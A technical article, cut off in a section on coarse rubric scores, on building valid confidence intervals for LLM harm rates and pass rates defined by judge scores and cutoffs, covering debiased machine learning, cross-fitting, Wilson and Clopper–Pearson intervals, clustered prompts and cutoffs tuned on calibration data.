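# Confidence intervals for harm rates and pass rates defined by a learned cutoff: debiased estimation with smoothed indicators

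## Thresholded harm rates and how estimation error is corrected

A thresholded harm rate is the share of a model's outputs whose harmfulness score exceeds a fixed cutoff, c. AI developers and outside testers use these rates to summarise how often a language model produces dangerous or abusive text. When the score measures quality instead, the same calculation gives a pass rate. The score is usually a number assigned by a judge, which is a second model or a classifier. The rate is the average of an indicator, a function that equals 1 when an output's score is above c and 0 otherwise.

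Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, a judge scores each from 0 to 1, and 80 scores exceed 0.5. The evaluation report then gives a harm rate of 8.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3% to 9.7%. Published work uses similar cutoffs. For example, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) scores the final response of each conversation from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT rubric and counts a score of at least 0.5 as a successful attack.

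The choice of cutoff can change a measured harm rate considerably. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied different cutoffs to the same judge scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 1,040 responses that one automated attack had drawn from two open-weight models. The attack's success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the maximum score counted as success.

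### Coverage, standard error and the root-n rate

If testers repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh prompts and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. The long-run share of intervals that contain the true rate is called coverage. An interval is valid when its coverage is at least its stated level.

What the "true rate" means also needs a word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the true rate is the average over that population. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a share p among n independent outputs it is

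√(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. With p = 0.08 and n = 1,000 the standard error is 0.0086, which gives the interval above. Since n stands under a square root, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is the root-n rate, and it means that halving the width of an interval takes four times as many outputs.

Standard errors can be too small if they wrongly assume that answers are independent. When an evaluation contains several questions about the same passage, the answers tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension benchmark, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. The same problem could arise in a red-teaming set with many variants of a single prompt.

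The formula also leaves out bias, the part of the error that does not average away. If an estimate is normally distributed and off by one standard error on average, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 83% of the time. If it is off by two, coverage drops to about 48%. When bias shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, coverage falls as the sample grows, because the interval narrows faster than its centre approaches the truth. The standard error also does not reflect the choice of how to define attack success. For the two attack success rates above, Miller's formula gives intervals of roughly 3.3% to 5.9% and 0.6% to 2.0%, which do not overlap, although the outputs and the judge's scores are identical.

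### Human labels for some of the outputs

Testers often want to know what human raters would say, not what the judge says. Human labels are expensive, so a typical data set looks like the one that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe: a large set of outputs with judge labels only, and a small set with both judge and human labels. Using the judge's labels alone gives a biased rate. Let θ be the true share of harmful outputs, q1 the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and q0 the share of harmless outputs that it clears. The judge's rate then settles at

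q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

If θ is 5%, q1 is 90% and q0 is 95%, this comes to 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate. Using more outputs narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this bias.

One remedy is to learn how the visible features of an output relate to the human verdict. Let Y equal 1 if a human rater would label the output harmful and 0 if not, and let X collect its features, such as the prompt, a numerical representation of the text and the judge's score. The harm probability γ0(x) is the probability that a rater would label an output with features x harmful. The human harm rate is the population average of this probability, θ0 = E[γ0(X)]. The function γ0 is called a nuisance function because the testers need to estimate it only to estimate θ0. The plug-in method fits an estimate γ̂ on the outputs with human labels and averages its predictions over all outputs.

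The learning methods that cope with rich features are biased by design. They regularise, which means they penalise complicated fits and so pull predictions toward a simpler pattern. This helps when predicting a single case, because accepting a little bias greatly reduces the variance, but it is a problem when estimating an average. Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh (2018), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning of Causal and Structural Effects*, point out that averaging over many cases reduces the variance without much affecting the bias, so the bias comes to dominate and the coverage of confidence intervals can be extremely poor.

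In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 outputs look harmless and have a harm probability of 1%, while the other 1,000 look suspicious and have a harm probability of 40%, so the true harm rate is 4.9%. The testers send half of the suspicious outputs to human raters but only one in fifty of the harmless-looking ones, so the harm rate among labelled outputs is nearly 30%. If a regularised fit pulls each group's estimate a tenth of the way toward that 30%, the estimates become 3.9% and 39.0%. Both estimates look reasonable, but the plug-in rate is 7.4%, about 50% higher than the true rate.

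### The orthogonal score

The outputs with human labels also reveal how wrong γ̂ is, and that information can repair the average. Let R equal 1 if an output has a human label and 0 if not, and let e0(x) be the probability that an output with features x receives one. The corrected formula, or score, for one output is

γ(X) + α(R, X)·(Y − γ(X)), with true weight α0(R, X) = R/e0(X).

The first term is the prediction. The second is the residual, the human label minus the prediction, multiplied by a weight. The weight is zero for outputs without labels, so their missing Y is not needed. For labelled outputs, the weight corrects for uneven labelling. If humans label one in fifty outputs of some kind, each labelled output counts as fifty. In the example, the weights are 50 and 2 and the weighted residuals average −2.5 percentage points, so subtracting 2.5 from 7.4 recovers 4.9. The corrected estimate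 has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the plug-in estimate was off by more than three standard errors.

Perfect weights make this look too easy. What matters is the case in which both γ and α are somewhat wrong, and a calculation in two steps settles it. It needs the assumption that, among outputs with the same features, the choice of which to label does not depend on how harmful they are. Under that assumption Y can give way to its average γ0(X), so the second term of the score has the average

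E[α(γ0 − γ)] = −E[α(γ − γ0)].

For the first term, note that the true weight α0 averages to 1 at every value of X. The bias of the prediction is therefore

E[γ] − θ0 = E[γ − γ0] = E[α0(γ − γ0)].

Adding the two lines gives the total error of the score:

E[score] − θ0 = −E[(α − α0)(γ − γ0)].

The error in the score's average depends only on the product of the error in γ and the error in α. If one of the two functions is right, a small error in the other does not change the average at all. A score is orthogonal if slight errors in its nuisance functions do not change its average to first order. Chernozhukov and colleagues give this identity for a class of targets that includes the mean with partial human labels. In the example, if the testers believe they labelled 2.2% of the harmless-looking outputs when they actually labelled 2%, the corrected rate becomes 5.1% instead of 4.9%. A ten per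 cent mistake in one weight, combined with a bias of 2.5 points in the predictions, produces an error of about a quarter of a point.

When testers pick the outputs to label purely at random, they know the weight exactly, so the product is zero however bad the predictions are. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers this setting and calls the correction for the average prediction error the "rectifier". *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) traces the method back to an older statistical literature on partly observed outcomes. Learning γ well still improves precision, even though validity does not depend on it. Suppose again that the true rate is 5% and the judge has q1 = 90% and q0 = 95%, with 500 human labels and 10,000 outputs that have only judge labels. The variance formulas of Chen and colleagues give a standard error of 0.97 percentage points from the human labels alone.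 Using the judge's raw label as the prediction raises it to 1.05, because the judge's many false alarms add noise. Using the probability of harm given the judge's label lowers it to 0.76.

### The Riesz representer

The weight α0 belongs to a general construction. Many targets have the form θ0 = E[m(W, γ0)], where W is all the data on one case and m is a known formula. If m is linear in γ, there is often a function α0 such that

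E[m(W, γ)] = E[α0·γ(X)] for every γ with a finite mean square.

This α0 is the Riesz representer of the target. *A Riesz Representer Perspective on Targeted Learning* (Balkus, Testa and Hejazi, 2026) briefly explains why it is the right weight. Because the target formula is linear, the bias of a plug-in estimate is the formula applied to the error γ̂ − γ0, which equals E[α0(γ̂ − γ0)] by the definition of α0. The average of α0 times the residual Y − γ̂(X) is the negative of this bias, so adding it to the plug-in estimate removes the bias.

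A Riesz representer exists only if the target is bounded by a constant multiple of the root-mean-square size of γ, so that a function that is small on average cannot produce a large target. With partial human labels, this condition fails if raters never label some kind of output, because no finite weight can make up for the missing labels. It also fails for the harm probability at one exact value of a continuous feature, because a function can have a tall spike there and still be close to zero on average.

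If α0 exists, testers can estimate it from data without knowing its formula. The mean squared distance E[(α − α0)²] equals E[α²] − 2E[m(W, α)] plus a constant, and neither of the first two terms contains α0. Testers minimise the sample version of those two terms, with a penalty for complicated fits, to get an estimate α̂. Estimating α0 this way is the "automatic" part of the method of Chernozhukov and colleagues.

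### Cross-fitting

The calculation above treated γ and α as fixed functions, independent of the outputs over which the score is averaged. That assumption fails if either function was learned from those same outputs. In the extreme case, a very flexible model can memorise every human label. All residuals are then zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate equals the plug-in estimate.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2018) show in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* that milder overfitting also causes problems. They construct an artificial estimate equal to the true function plus a tiny fraction of each observation's own noise. This estimate approaches the truth at nearly the root-n rate, which is about as good as estimation gets. But if the same data are used for both steps, a remainder term that should vanish grows without limit as the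 sample grows.

Cross-fitting prevents this. The testers split the data at random into K folds, often five or ten. For each fold, they fit γ̂ and α̂ on the other folds and evaluate the score on the remaining fold. The average of all n scores is the estimate, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, as if the nuisance functions had been known. Every output contributes to both fitting and evaluation. The random split adds some noise. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, repeated one estimate from about 400 observations with five different splits and got results that differed by roughly 30% of a standard error. They recommend running several splits and reporting the median.

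Debiased machine learning combines an orthogonal score with cross-fitting. Ahrens and colleagues test what each contributes in a simulation modelled on 9,915 households, where the target is the average effect of pension-plan eligibility on savings. With both, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth 94.5% of the time. With the orthogonal score but no cross-fitting, coverage was 91.1%. With cross-fitting but either of two common non-orthogonal scores, coverage was only 83.4% and 85.1%, even though those intervals used the true spread of the estimates, which no analyst would know in practice. The ranking is more informative than the 94.5% figure because the simulation favours the estimators: random forests both generated the artificial data and estimated the nuisance functions.

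### The n^(−1/4) requirement

An orthogonal score leaves a product of two first-stage errors, one in γ̂ and one in α̂. Each error is the root-mean-square distance between the estimated nuisance function and the true one. For a valid interval, their product must be negligible next to the standard error, which is of order n^(−1/2). This holds if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), because their product then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). With 10,000 outputs, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. The first-stage estimates can therefore be much less accurate than the final estimate, which makes it possible to use machine learning for them.

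For targets that are linear in γ, γ̂ can converge slowly if α̂ converges fast enough to compensate. Linearizing a target that is nonlinear in γ leaves a remainder of the order of the squared error in γ̂. A more accurate α̂ does not reduce this remainder, so γ̂ must converge faster than n^(−1/4) however accurate α̂ is.

It is hard to know whether a given learner attains the required n^(−1/4) rate. The usual guarantees assume that the true function has some structure, for example that only a few features matter, and many of these guarantees do not apply to standard software with default settings. Ahrens and colleagues add that no known method attains the rate for a high-dimensional function without some simplifying structure. A harm probability that depends on the full text of an output is a high-dimensional function, so anyone who relies on this rate is assuming that the features capture harm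 in some fairly simple way.

### Small errors near a cutoff

So far the target has been a plain average of harm probabilities. With the cutoff restored at 0.5, the harm rate is the share of outputs whose true harm probability is above 0.5. Replacing the true probabilities with estimates shifts each one slightly. If an output's true probability is 0.90 and its estimate is 0.87, it is still above the cutoff and the count does not change. If the true probability is 0.51 and the estimate is 0.49, the output falls below the cutoff and its contribution drops from 1 to 0. In an average of the probabilities, that same error would lower its contribution by only 0.02.

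The effect of score errors on the rate depends on how many scores lie near the cutoff. If 3% of the scores are less than 0.02 above it and all of them shift down by 0.02, the rate falls by three percentage points. If no scores are near the cutoff, the rate doesn't change. The comparison by Wan and colleagues includes an example of each case, although there the cutoff moved rather than the scores. The rate from their judge on a 1-to-5 scale fell from 4.6% to 1.3% as the cutoff rose, whereas a judge on a 0-to-10 scale, whose scores clustered at the two ends, gave rates between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff they tried.

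An orthogonal score uses the slope of the target formula to cancel the effect of small estimation errors, but an indicator has no useful slope because it is flat on both sides of the cutoff and jumps at the cutoff itself. *Debiased Machine Learning when Nuisance Parameters Appear in Indicator Functions* (Park, 2024) addresses this gap in the standard theory and proposes replacing the jump with a steep but smooth curve. Park's theorems concern the average gain from treating only those who benefit, so applying them to harm rates requires a further derivation, and the result depends on which quantity the harm rate represents. The question throughout is when a confidence interval is valid for a rate defined by an estimated score or cutoff.

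## What a rate above a cutoff can mean

A harm rate of 8% in an evaluation report can estimate any of at least six different quantities. Comparing two rates makes little sense if they estimate different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this point about attack success rates and recommend that testers define the quantity first. In the table, S is the score from a frozen judge, one whose weights, instructions and settings the testers no longer change. A gate is a rule that selects outputs by their features, for instance to block them or send them for review.

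| Target | Formula | Estimated quantity inside an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, fixed cutoff | P(S > c) | None |
| Flag rate, tuned cutoff | P(S > ĉ) | The cutoff ĉ |
| Rate above the cutoff | P(γ0(X) > c) | The function γ0 |
| Excess harm | E[max(γ0(X) − c, 0)] | The function γ0, though the integrand has only a kink |
| Gated harm | E[Y·1(gate selects X)] | None for a frozen gate; γ0 if the gate selects outputs with γ0(X) > c |
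| Human harm rate | E[Y] = E[γ0(X)] | None, since there is no indicator |

Excess harm is a target with an indicator because max(γ0 − c, 0) equals (γ0 − c) times the indicator that γ0 exceeds c. When the cutoff is tuned on data, the indicator contains a single estimated number instead of an estimated function, and this case needs separate treatment.

### The flag rate of a frozen judge

A frozen judge with a fixed cutoff turns each output into a 0 or 1, though it may be wrong about many of them. If the outputs are independent draws from one population, the number of flagged outputs follows a binomial distribution and the flag rate is an ordinary mean, with no nuisance function to estimate and nothing to correct. The same holds for a judge whose verdicts are partly random, since that randomness is part of each draw. Testers have to choose the judge and the cutoff without looking at the outputs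 they will count.

The interval used so far relies on a normal approximation and computes the standard error from the observed rate p̂. That works when 80 of 1,000 outputs are flagged. When none are flagged, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, even though the test hasn't proved the model harmless.

The Wilson interval takes the standard error from the candidate rate instead. It contains every rate p that satisfies

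|p̂ − p| ≤ z·√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, whose solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 80 flagged outputs in 1,000, the Wilson interval is 6.5% to 9.8%, close to the normal interval of 6.3% to 9.7%. The two differ more for 2 in 200. The normal interval is −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 3.6%.

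If the judge flags nothing, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.7% for 100 outputs and 0.38% for 1,000. A simpler bound, the rule of three, comes from the binomial distribution. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. If none of 1,000 outputs is flagged, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flag rate is below 0.3%. This bound is lower than the Wilson limit because it puts the whole 5% error probability on one side.

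The normal interval's undercoverage depends on the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and found that nominal 95% intervals covered the truth 92.5% of the time with 100 observations. Harm rates usually lie near zero, where the problem is worse. For a true rate of 2% and 100 outputs, a direct binomial calculation gives coverage of 87%, and nearly all the failures are samples with no flagged output. More data does not help if the events are proportionally rarer. With a true rate of 0.1% and 2,000 outputs, coverage is 86%. The expected number of flagged outputs is two in both cases, and this number is a better guide than n to whether the normal interval is usable.

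Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared several intervals on simulated pass rates from 2% to 98%, with at most 100 items. On average, the normal interval contained the true rate 82.6% of the time, the Wilson interval 95.3%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, 97.6%. In the worst setting, their coverage was 16.6%, 90.8% and 95.0%, respectively. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed outputs, did no better than the normal interval, since resampling a set with no flagged outputs cannot produce any.

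Arawjo and Bowyer et al. both prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. The choice is less clear for a safety claim, because only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, and in Arawjo's simulations it was about a tenth wider on average.

### Several outputs from one prompt

Testers often sample a model many times on each prompt. The outputs are then no longer independent draws, because some prompts elicit harmful text far more easily than others. Let there be m prompts with K outputs each, and let p_i be the probability that an output for prompt i gets flagged. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from the randomness of the answers. For a flag rate the variance is

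(1/m)·{Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/K}.

A larger K shrinks only the second term.

Suppose a test set has 200 prompts with 10 outputs each. One prompt in ten produces flagged text 80% of the time and the others never do, so the flag rate is 8%. Treating the 2,000 outputs as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The correct standard error is 1.7 points, about what 250 independent outputs would give. Sampling each prompt 100 times instead of 10 would leave it at 1.7 points, while using 2,000 different prompts with one output each would reduce it to 0.6.

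The remedy is simple when every prompt has the same number of outputs. Testers average the flags within each prompt and divide the standard deviation of those m averages by √m. For prompts with unequal numbers of outputs, Miller gives a clustered standard error, which adds to the usual variance the products of the deviations of every pair of outputs from the same prompt:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²)·Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄), summed over ordered pairs i ≠ j that share a prompt.

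Survey statisticians account for clustering in the Wilson formula by replacing n with the effective sample size. With 250 in place of 2,000, the interval in the example runs from 5.2% to 12.0%.

This correction also needs a reasonable number of prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors still gave intervals with too little coverage when there were few clusters. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached the nominal level. However, their simulation favours that model because they used the same model to generate the data.

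If no output is flagged, the data contain no information about clustering, so a cautious bound uses the number of prompts instead of the number of outputs. The chance that a prompt yields at least one flagged output in K tries is no smaller than its flag rate, so the rule of three applied to 200 clean prompts bounds the flag rate by 1.5%. Applying the rule to the 2,000 outputs would give 0.15%, but that bound is valid only if the outputs are independent.

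All of this assumes that the prompts represent a wider population. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader set of similar questions. The same distinction applies to harm rates. For the fixed list of 200 prompts, only the randomness of the answers matters, and the standard error is 0.3 points. The independence formula gives 0.6 points, which is too large for the fixed list and too small for the wider population.

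Repeated sampling can also change what an attack success rate measures. Some attack success rates are the share of prompts for which at least one of K outputs is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of prompts with 392 outputs per prompt, while a rival succeeded on 31% with one output per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per output has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

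A best-of-K rate is still an ordinary mean over prompts, but it magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless outputs 92% of the time.

### Flagged outputs and harmful outputs

The judge's errors make its flag rate differ from the human harm rate, and the gap can vary from one model to the next. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each of two systems' outputs are truly harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it flags 60% of the first system's outputs and 46% of the second's. For the first system, the judge misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones; for the second, it misses 24% and wrongly flags 16%. Comparing flag rates would make the second system look safer, although the two are equally harmful.

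Comparisons can produce false positives even when the judge and raters agree closely. In simulated comparisons with scores from 1 to 5, Arawjo found that false positives peaked when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually describe as almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it.

If raters label a random sample, the human harm rate is an ordinary mean and the intervals above apply to their labels. Combining a few human labels with many judge scores requires the correction from the previous section.

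### How the features change the rate above the cutoff

The rate above the cutoff, P(γ0(X) > c), depends on both the model under test and which features X contains. The harm probability γ0(x) is an average over all outputs that share the features x, so with coarser features, each average covers more varied outputs.

Medical statisticians know the two extremes from the predictiveness curve, which plots predicted risks in order of size. As Choodari-Oskooei, Royston and Parmar (2015) explain in *The extension of total gain (TG) statistic in survival models*, an uninformative predictor gives every case a risk equal to the prevalence, the overall share of cases with the condition. A perfect predictor gives a risk of 1 to the cases with the condition and 0 to the rest. So if X determined the label, the rate above any cutoff between 0 and 1 would equal the prevalence of harm.

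Between these extremes, the rate can rise or fall. For example, three teams might use different features to assess a model whose outputs are harmful 25% of the time, all with a cutoff of 0.5. The first team has no features. The second knows only the topic, and the probability of harm is 60% for the 40% of outputs on risky topics and about 1.7% for the rest. The third has features that determine the label.

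| Features | Rate above 0.5 | Excess harm | Human harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 25% |
| Topic only | 40% | 0.04 | 25% |
| Enough to determine the label | 25% | 0.125 | 25% |

Each team's figures are correct for its own features, so a larger sample would not reduce the difference between their rates above the cutoff. Similarly, in genetic risk prediction, adding variants to a model may increase the share of people above a risk threshold, according to *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*. The only general limit on the rate above the cutoff is the prevalence divided by c, which is 50% here.

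Excess harm also depends on the features, but more predictably. Splitting a group into subgroups with different harm probabilities can raise the group's average excess harm but never lower it, because max(t − c, 0) is convex in t. The human harm rate does not depend on the features.

Even the full text of an output may not determine the label, because raters disagree. If Y is the verdict of a randomly chosen rater and X is the full text, γ0(X) is the share of raters who would call the output harmful. The rate above 0.5 is then the share of outputs that a majority would call harmful, which is a natural safety metric. If X contains only coarser features, a harm probability of 0.6 could mean that raters disagree about each output or that the features group clearly harmful outputs with clearly harmless ones. A report of a rate above the cutoff therefore needs to specify X.

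### A running example

Suppose the harm probability γ0(X) follows a Beta(1,3) distribution, the cutoff is 0.5, and human raters have labelled a random sample of n = 2,000 outputs. The density of this distribution is 3(1 − t)² for t between 0 and 1, so low harm probabilities are common and high ones rare. Its mean gives a prevalence of 1/4, or 25%. The share of outputs with a harm probability above t is (1 − t)³, so the rate above the cutoff is

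P(γ0(X) > 0.5) = 0.5³ = 0.125.

Excess harm is the area under that same share to the right of the cutoff:

E[max(γ0(X) − c, 0)] = ∫ (1 − t)³ dt from c to 1 = (1 − c)⁴/4 = 0.0156.

One output in eight is above the cutoff, and those outputs exceed it by 0.125 on average. About 1.5% of all outputs, or 30 of the 2,000, have a harm probability within one percentage point of the cutoff.

If the testers knew γ0 exactly, they could count the outputs above the cutoff, and their estimate of the rate would have a standard error of 0.74 percentage points. In practice they have 2,000 labels of 0 or 1, and they can't tell from a single label whether the output's harm probability was 0.49 or 0.51.

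### Harm behind a gate

Gated harm is the share of all outputs that the gate selects and that a rater would label harmful. If the gate is a filter that blocks what it selects, gated harm is the harm it catches, and the human harm rate minus gated harm is the harm that reaches users.

Gated harm is easy to estimate when the gate is frozen. Suppose engineers fitted a function g on earlier data and the filter blocks outputs with g(X) above c. Testers draw a fresh random sample, have people label it, and average the product of Y and the indicator that g(X) exceeds c. Each product is 0 or 1, so the count of ones is again binomial if the outputs are independent. If 140 of 2,000 fresh outputs are both harmful and selected, estimated gated harm is 7.0%, with a Wilson interval from 6.0% to 8.2%. The share of selected outputs that are harmful is also an ordinary mean, taken over those outputs only.

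These intervals are valid even if g fits poorly. A poor gate catches less harm, and the estimate correctly reflects that. But the labels have to be fresh, for the same reason that cross-fitting keeps fitting and evaluation separate.

Things change when the target is the harm behind the ideal gate, which selects outputs whose true harm probability exceeds c. Two steps connect this quantity to the other targets. The gate depends only on X, so within the average Y can give way to its mean γ0(X):

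E[Y·1(γ0(X) > c)] = E[γ0(X)·1(γ0(X) > c)].

Writing γ0 as (γ0 − c) + c then splits the right-hand side:

E[Y·1(γ0(X) > c)] = excess harm + c × rate above the cutoff.

In the running example this is 0.0156 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0781. The ideal gate selects 12.5% of outputs, of which 62.5% are harmful, so it catches 7.8 percentage points of the 25% harm rate. The other 17.2 points come from the many outputs below the cutoff, each of which is more likely to be harmless than harmful.

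The two terms behave differently when γ0 is an estimate. The rate above the cutoff has the indicator's jump, but the integrand of excess harm is zero at the cutoff, so moving an output across the cutoff barely changes excess harm. *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2025) explains a similar difference for policies that treat only the people who benefit, where a welfare target may be estimable at the root-n rate but a more general value target usually is not. In the running example, the term with the jump supplies four-fifths of gated harm, so a method that works only for excess harm would leave most of the total without a valid interval.

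## Cutoffs tuned on data when the judge is fixed

Even with a frozen judge, testers often set the cutoff from data. They may choose the score that only 5% of benign outputs exceed, or the score at which the judge's flags agree most often with human labels. Either way, the indicator contains one estimated number, ĉ, which is much easier to handle than an estimated function.

When testers tune the cutoff on data, they can estimate either of two flag rates. One is the rate at the cutoff they chose, say 0.62. If they chose it without using the outputs they count, the intervals for a fixed cutoff apply. The other is the rate at the ideal cutoff, which they would have found with unlimited data. An interval for that rate must also account for the error in the tuned cutoff, ĉ.

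### Cutoffs set at a quantile

Suppose testers score a calibration sample of m benign outputs and set the cutoff ĉ at the q-quantile of those scores. With q = 0.95, the judge flags 5% of the sample. The testers then count flags among n outputs from the tested model. Let c be the q-quantile of scores in the whole benign population, and let f_cal(c) and f_target(c) be the densities at c of the benign scores and the tested model's scores.

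The share of calibration scores below c varies around q with the binomial variance q(1 − q)/m. If that share is too low by a small amount d, ĉ lies above c by about d/f_cal(c), the distance that takes in a further share d of the scores. The variance of ĉ is therefore about q(1 − q)/(m·f_cal(c)²). Raising the cutoff by a distance t lowers the flag rate by about t·f_target(c). Since the calibration sample and the tested outputs are independent, the variances add up:

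Var(flag rate) ≈ p(1 − p)/n + (f_target(c)/f_cal(c))²·q(1 − q)/m.

Suppose q = 0.95, m = 400 and the flag rate is 30% on 2,000 tested outputs, with densities of 0.8 for the tested model and 0.5 for the benign outputs. The binomial standard error is 0.010 and the error in the cutoff contributes 0.017, for a combined standard error of 0.020. Including the cutoff error widens the 95% interval from 28–32% to 26–34%. The narrower interval would contain the flag rate at the ideal cutoff only about 68% of the time.

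Testing more outputs makes the mismatch worse. With 20,000 outputs, the binomial standard error falls to 0.003, but the true standard error is still 0.018, and coverage drops to 28%. More calibration data reduces the mismatch. With 2,000 tested outputs, about 5,500 benign calibration outputs would bring the true standard error within 10% of the binomial figure. Stricter cutoffs require even more, because benign scores are sparse in the tail. If the tail is exponential, lowering the benign flag rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the variance of ĉ by about five.

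Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem when they set a diagnostic cutoff to give a chosen specificity, the share of healthy patients below it, and then estimate sensitivity, the share of sick patients above it. Zhou and Qin (2003) give the variance formula above in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*. They trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Kristian Linnet, who showed that intervals ignoring the error in the cutoff can fall far short of their stated coverage.

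The formula is awkward to use because it requires two densities at a single point, and density estimates from small samples are poor. Zhou and Qin avoid estimating densities by using a bootstrap. They resample the two groups separately, recompute the cutoff and the sensitivity each time, and use the standard deviation of the sensitivities as the standard error. They also add about two successes and two failures to the counts, which pulls extreme estimates away from 0 and 1.

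In small samples, coverage can depend strongly on how the interval is built. With 20 patients per group, a true sensitivity of 93% and specificity fixed at 80%, the better of Zhou and Qin's two intervals covered the truth 92.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a standard bias-corrected bootstrap interval. On real data from 21 melanoma patients and 51 patients with benign lesions, the estimated sensitivity was 0.71, but the bias-corrected interval was the single point 1.00. Zhou and Qin's interval ran from 0.29 to 0.93.

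They report that even their method is still unsatisfactory in small samples when sensitivity is above 95%. Low harm rates probably cause the same difficulty, because one of the two counts is again tiny. Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023) extend score intervals, which include the Wilson interval, to estimated cutoffs and prove that a bootstrap variance is consistent in this setting.

### Why a quantile cutoff needs no smoothing

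The derivation above uses the slope of the flag rate, even though a single output's indicator has no useful slope. This works because each output's indicator jumps when the cutoff passes that output's score, and these scores differ. If the scores have a density, the population average of these indicators is a smooth curve in c with slope −f_target(c). Replacing the indicator with a sigmoid would add bias without any benefit.

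The flag rate in a finite sample is still a step function of the cutoff, but its steps are small. In the example, ĉ typically differs from c by 0.022, and about 35 of the 2,000 tested outputs have scores between the two. Chance variation in that count is about six outputs, or 0.3 percentage points of the flag rate, and this variation in the rate shrinks faster than 1/√n.

*Estimation of semiparametric models when the criterion function is not smooth* (Chen, Linton and Van Keilegom, 2003) gives general conditions under which estimators built from formulas with jumps are still asymptotically normal and the bootstrap gives valid confidence regions. One of its two examples is a "hit rate". The formula for a single case may jump as long as its population average is smooth. When the only estimated quantity is a single number, such as the cutoff, it is enough for the scores to have a density there.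 An estimated function inside the indicator requires stronger conditions.

Independence between the two samples also matters. If testers set the cutoff at the 95% quantile of the same outputs they then count, the flag rate will be 5% no matter how the model behaves.

### How far the benign flag rate can stray

Testers who aim for a 5% benign flag rate will not get exactly 5% on new benign outputs. *A Few Large Shifts*, a 2025 paper on detecting adversarial inputs, uses a rule with a finite-sample guarantee. The rule sorts the m calibration scores and takes the one in position (m + 1)(1 − 0.05), rounded up, as the cutoff. With m = 400, the cutoff is the 381st score. The expected benign flag rate is then at most 5% if new benign outputs come from the same population as the calibration sample.

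The guarantee is an average over calibration samples, so the benign flag rate for any one sample can be higher. For continuous scores, the true benign flag rate at the 381st score lies between about 3% and 7% in 95% of calibration samples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound for a single sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the benign flag rate is at most the nominal rate plus √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). For m = 400 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 11.8%. It is loose because it uses an inequality that holds at every possible cutoff at once.

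Repeated calibration shows the same spread in practice. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), a nominal 5% cutoff produced false-positive rates from 2.4% to 8.6% over 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 cases. The standard deviation was 1.8 points, and binomial variation alone would give 1.7 points with 200 benign calibration cases and 800 benign test cases. Recall, the share of watermarked items the detector caught, had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. This larger spread would be expected if watermarked items are much denser near the cutoff than unmarked ones.

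Controlling the benign flag rate therefore gives little information about the error in a harm rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* likewise notes that false-positive control alone does not bound the shift in the cutoff or the share of unsafe cases missed.

### Coarse scores

Many judges grade on a rubric from 1 to 5. These scores have no density, so the variance formula does not apply, and a quantile cutoff can only move from one level to the next.

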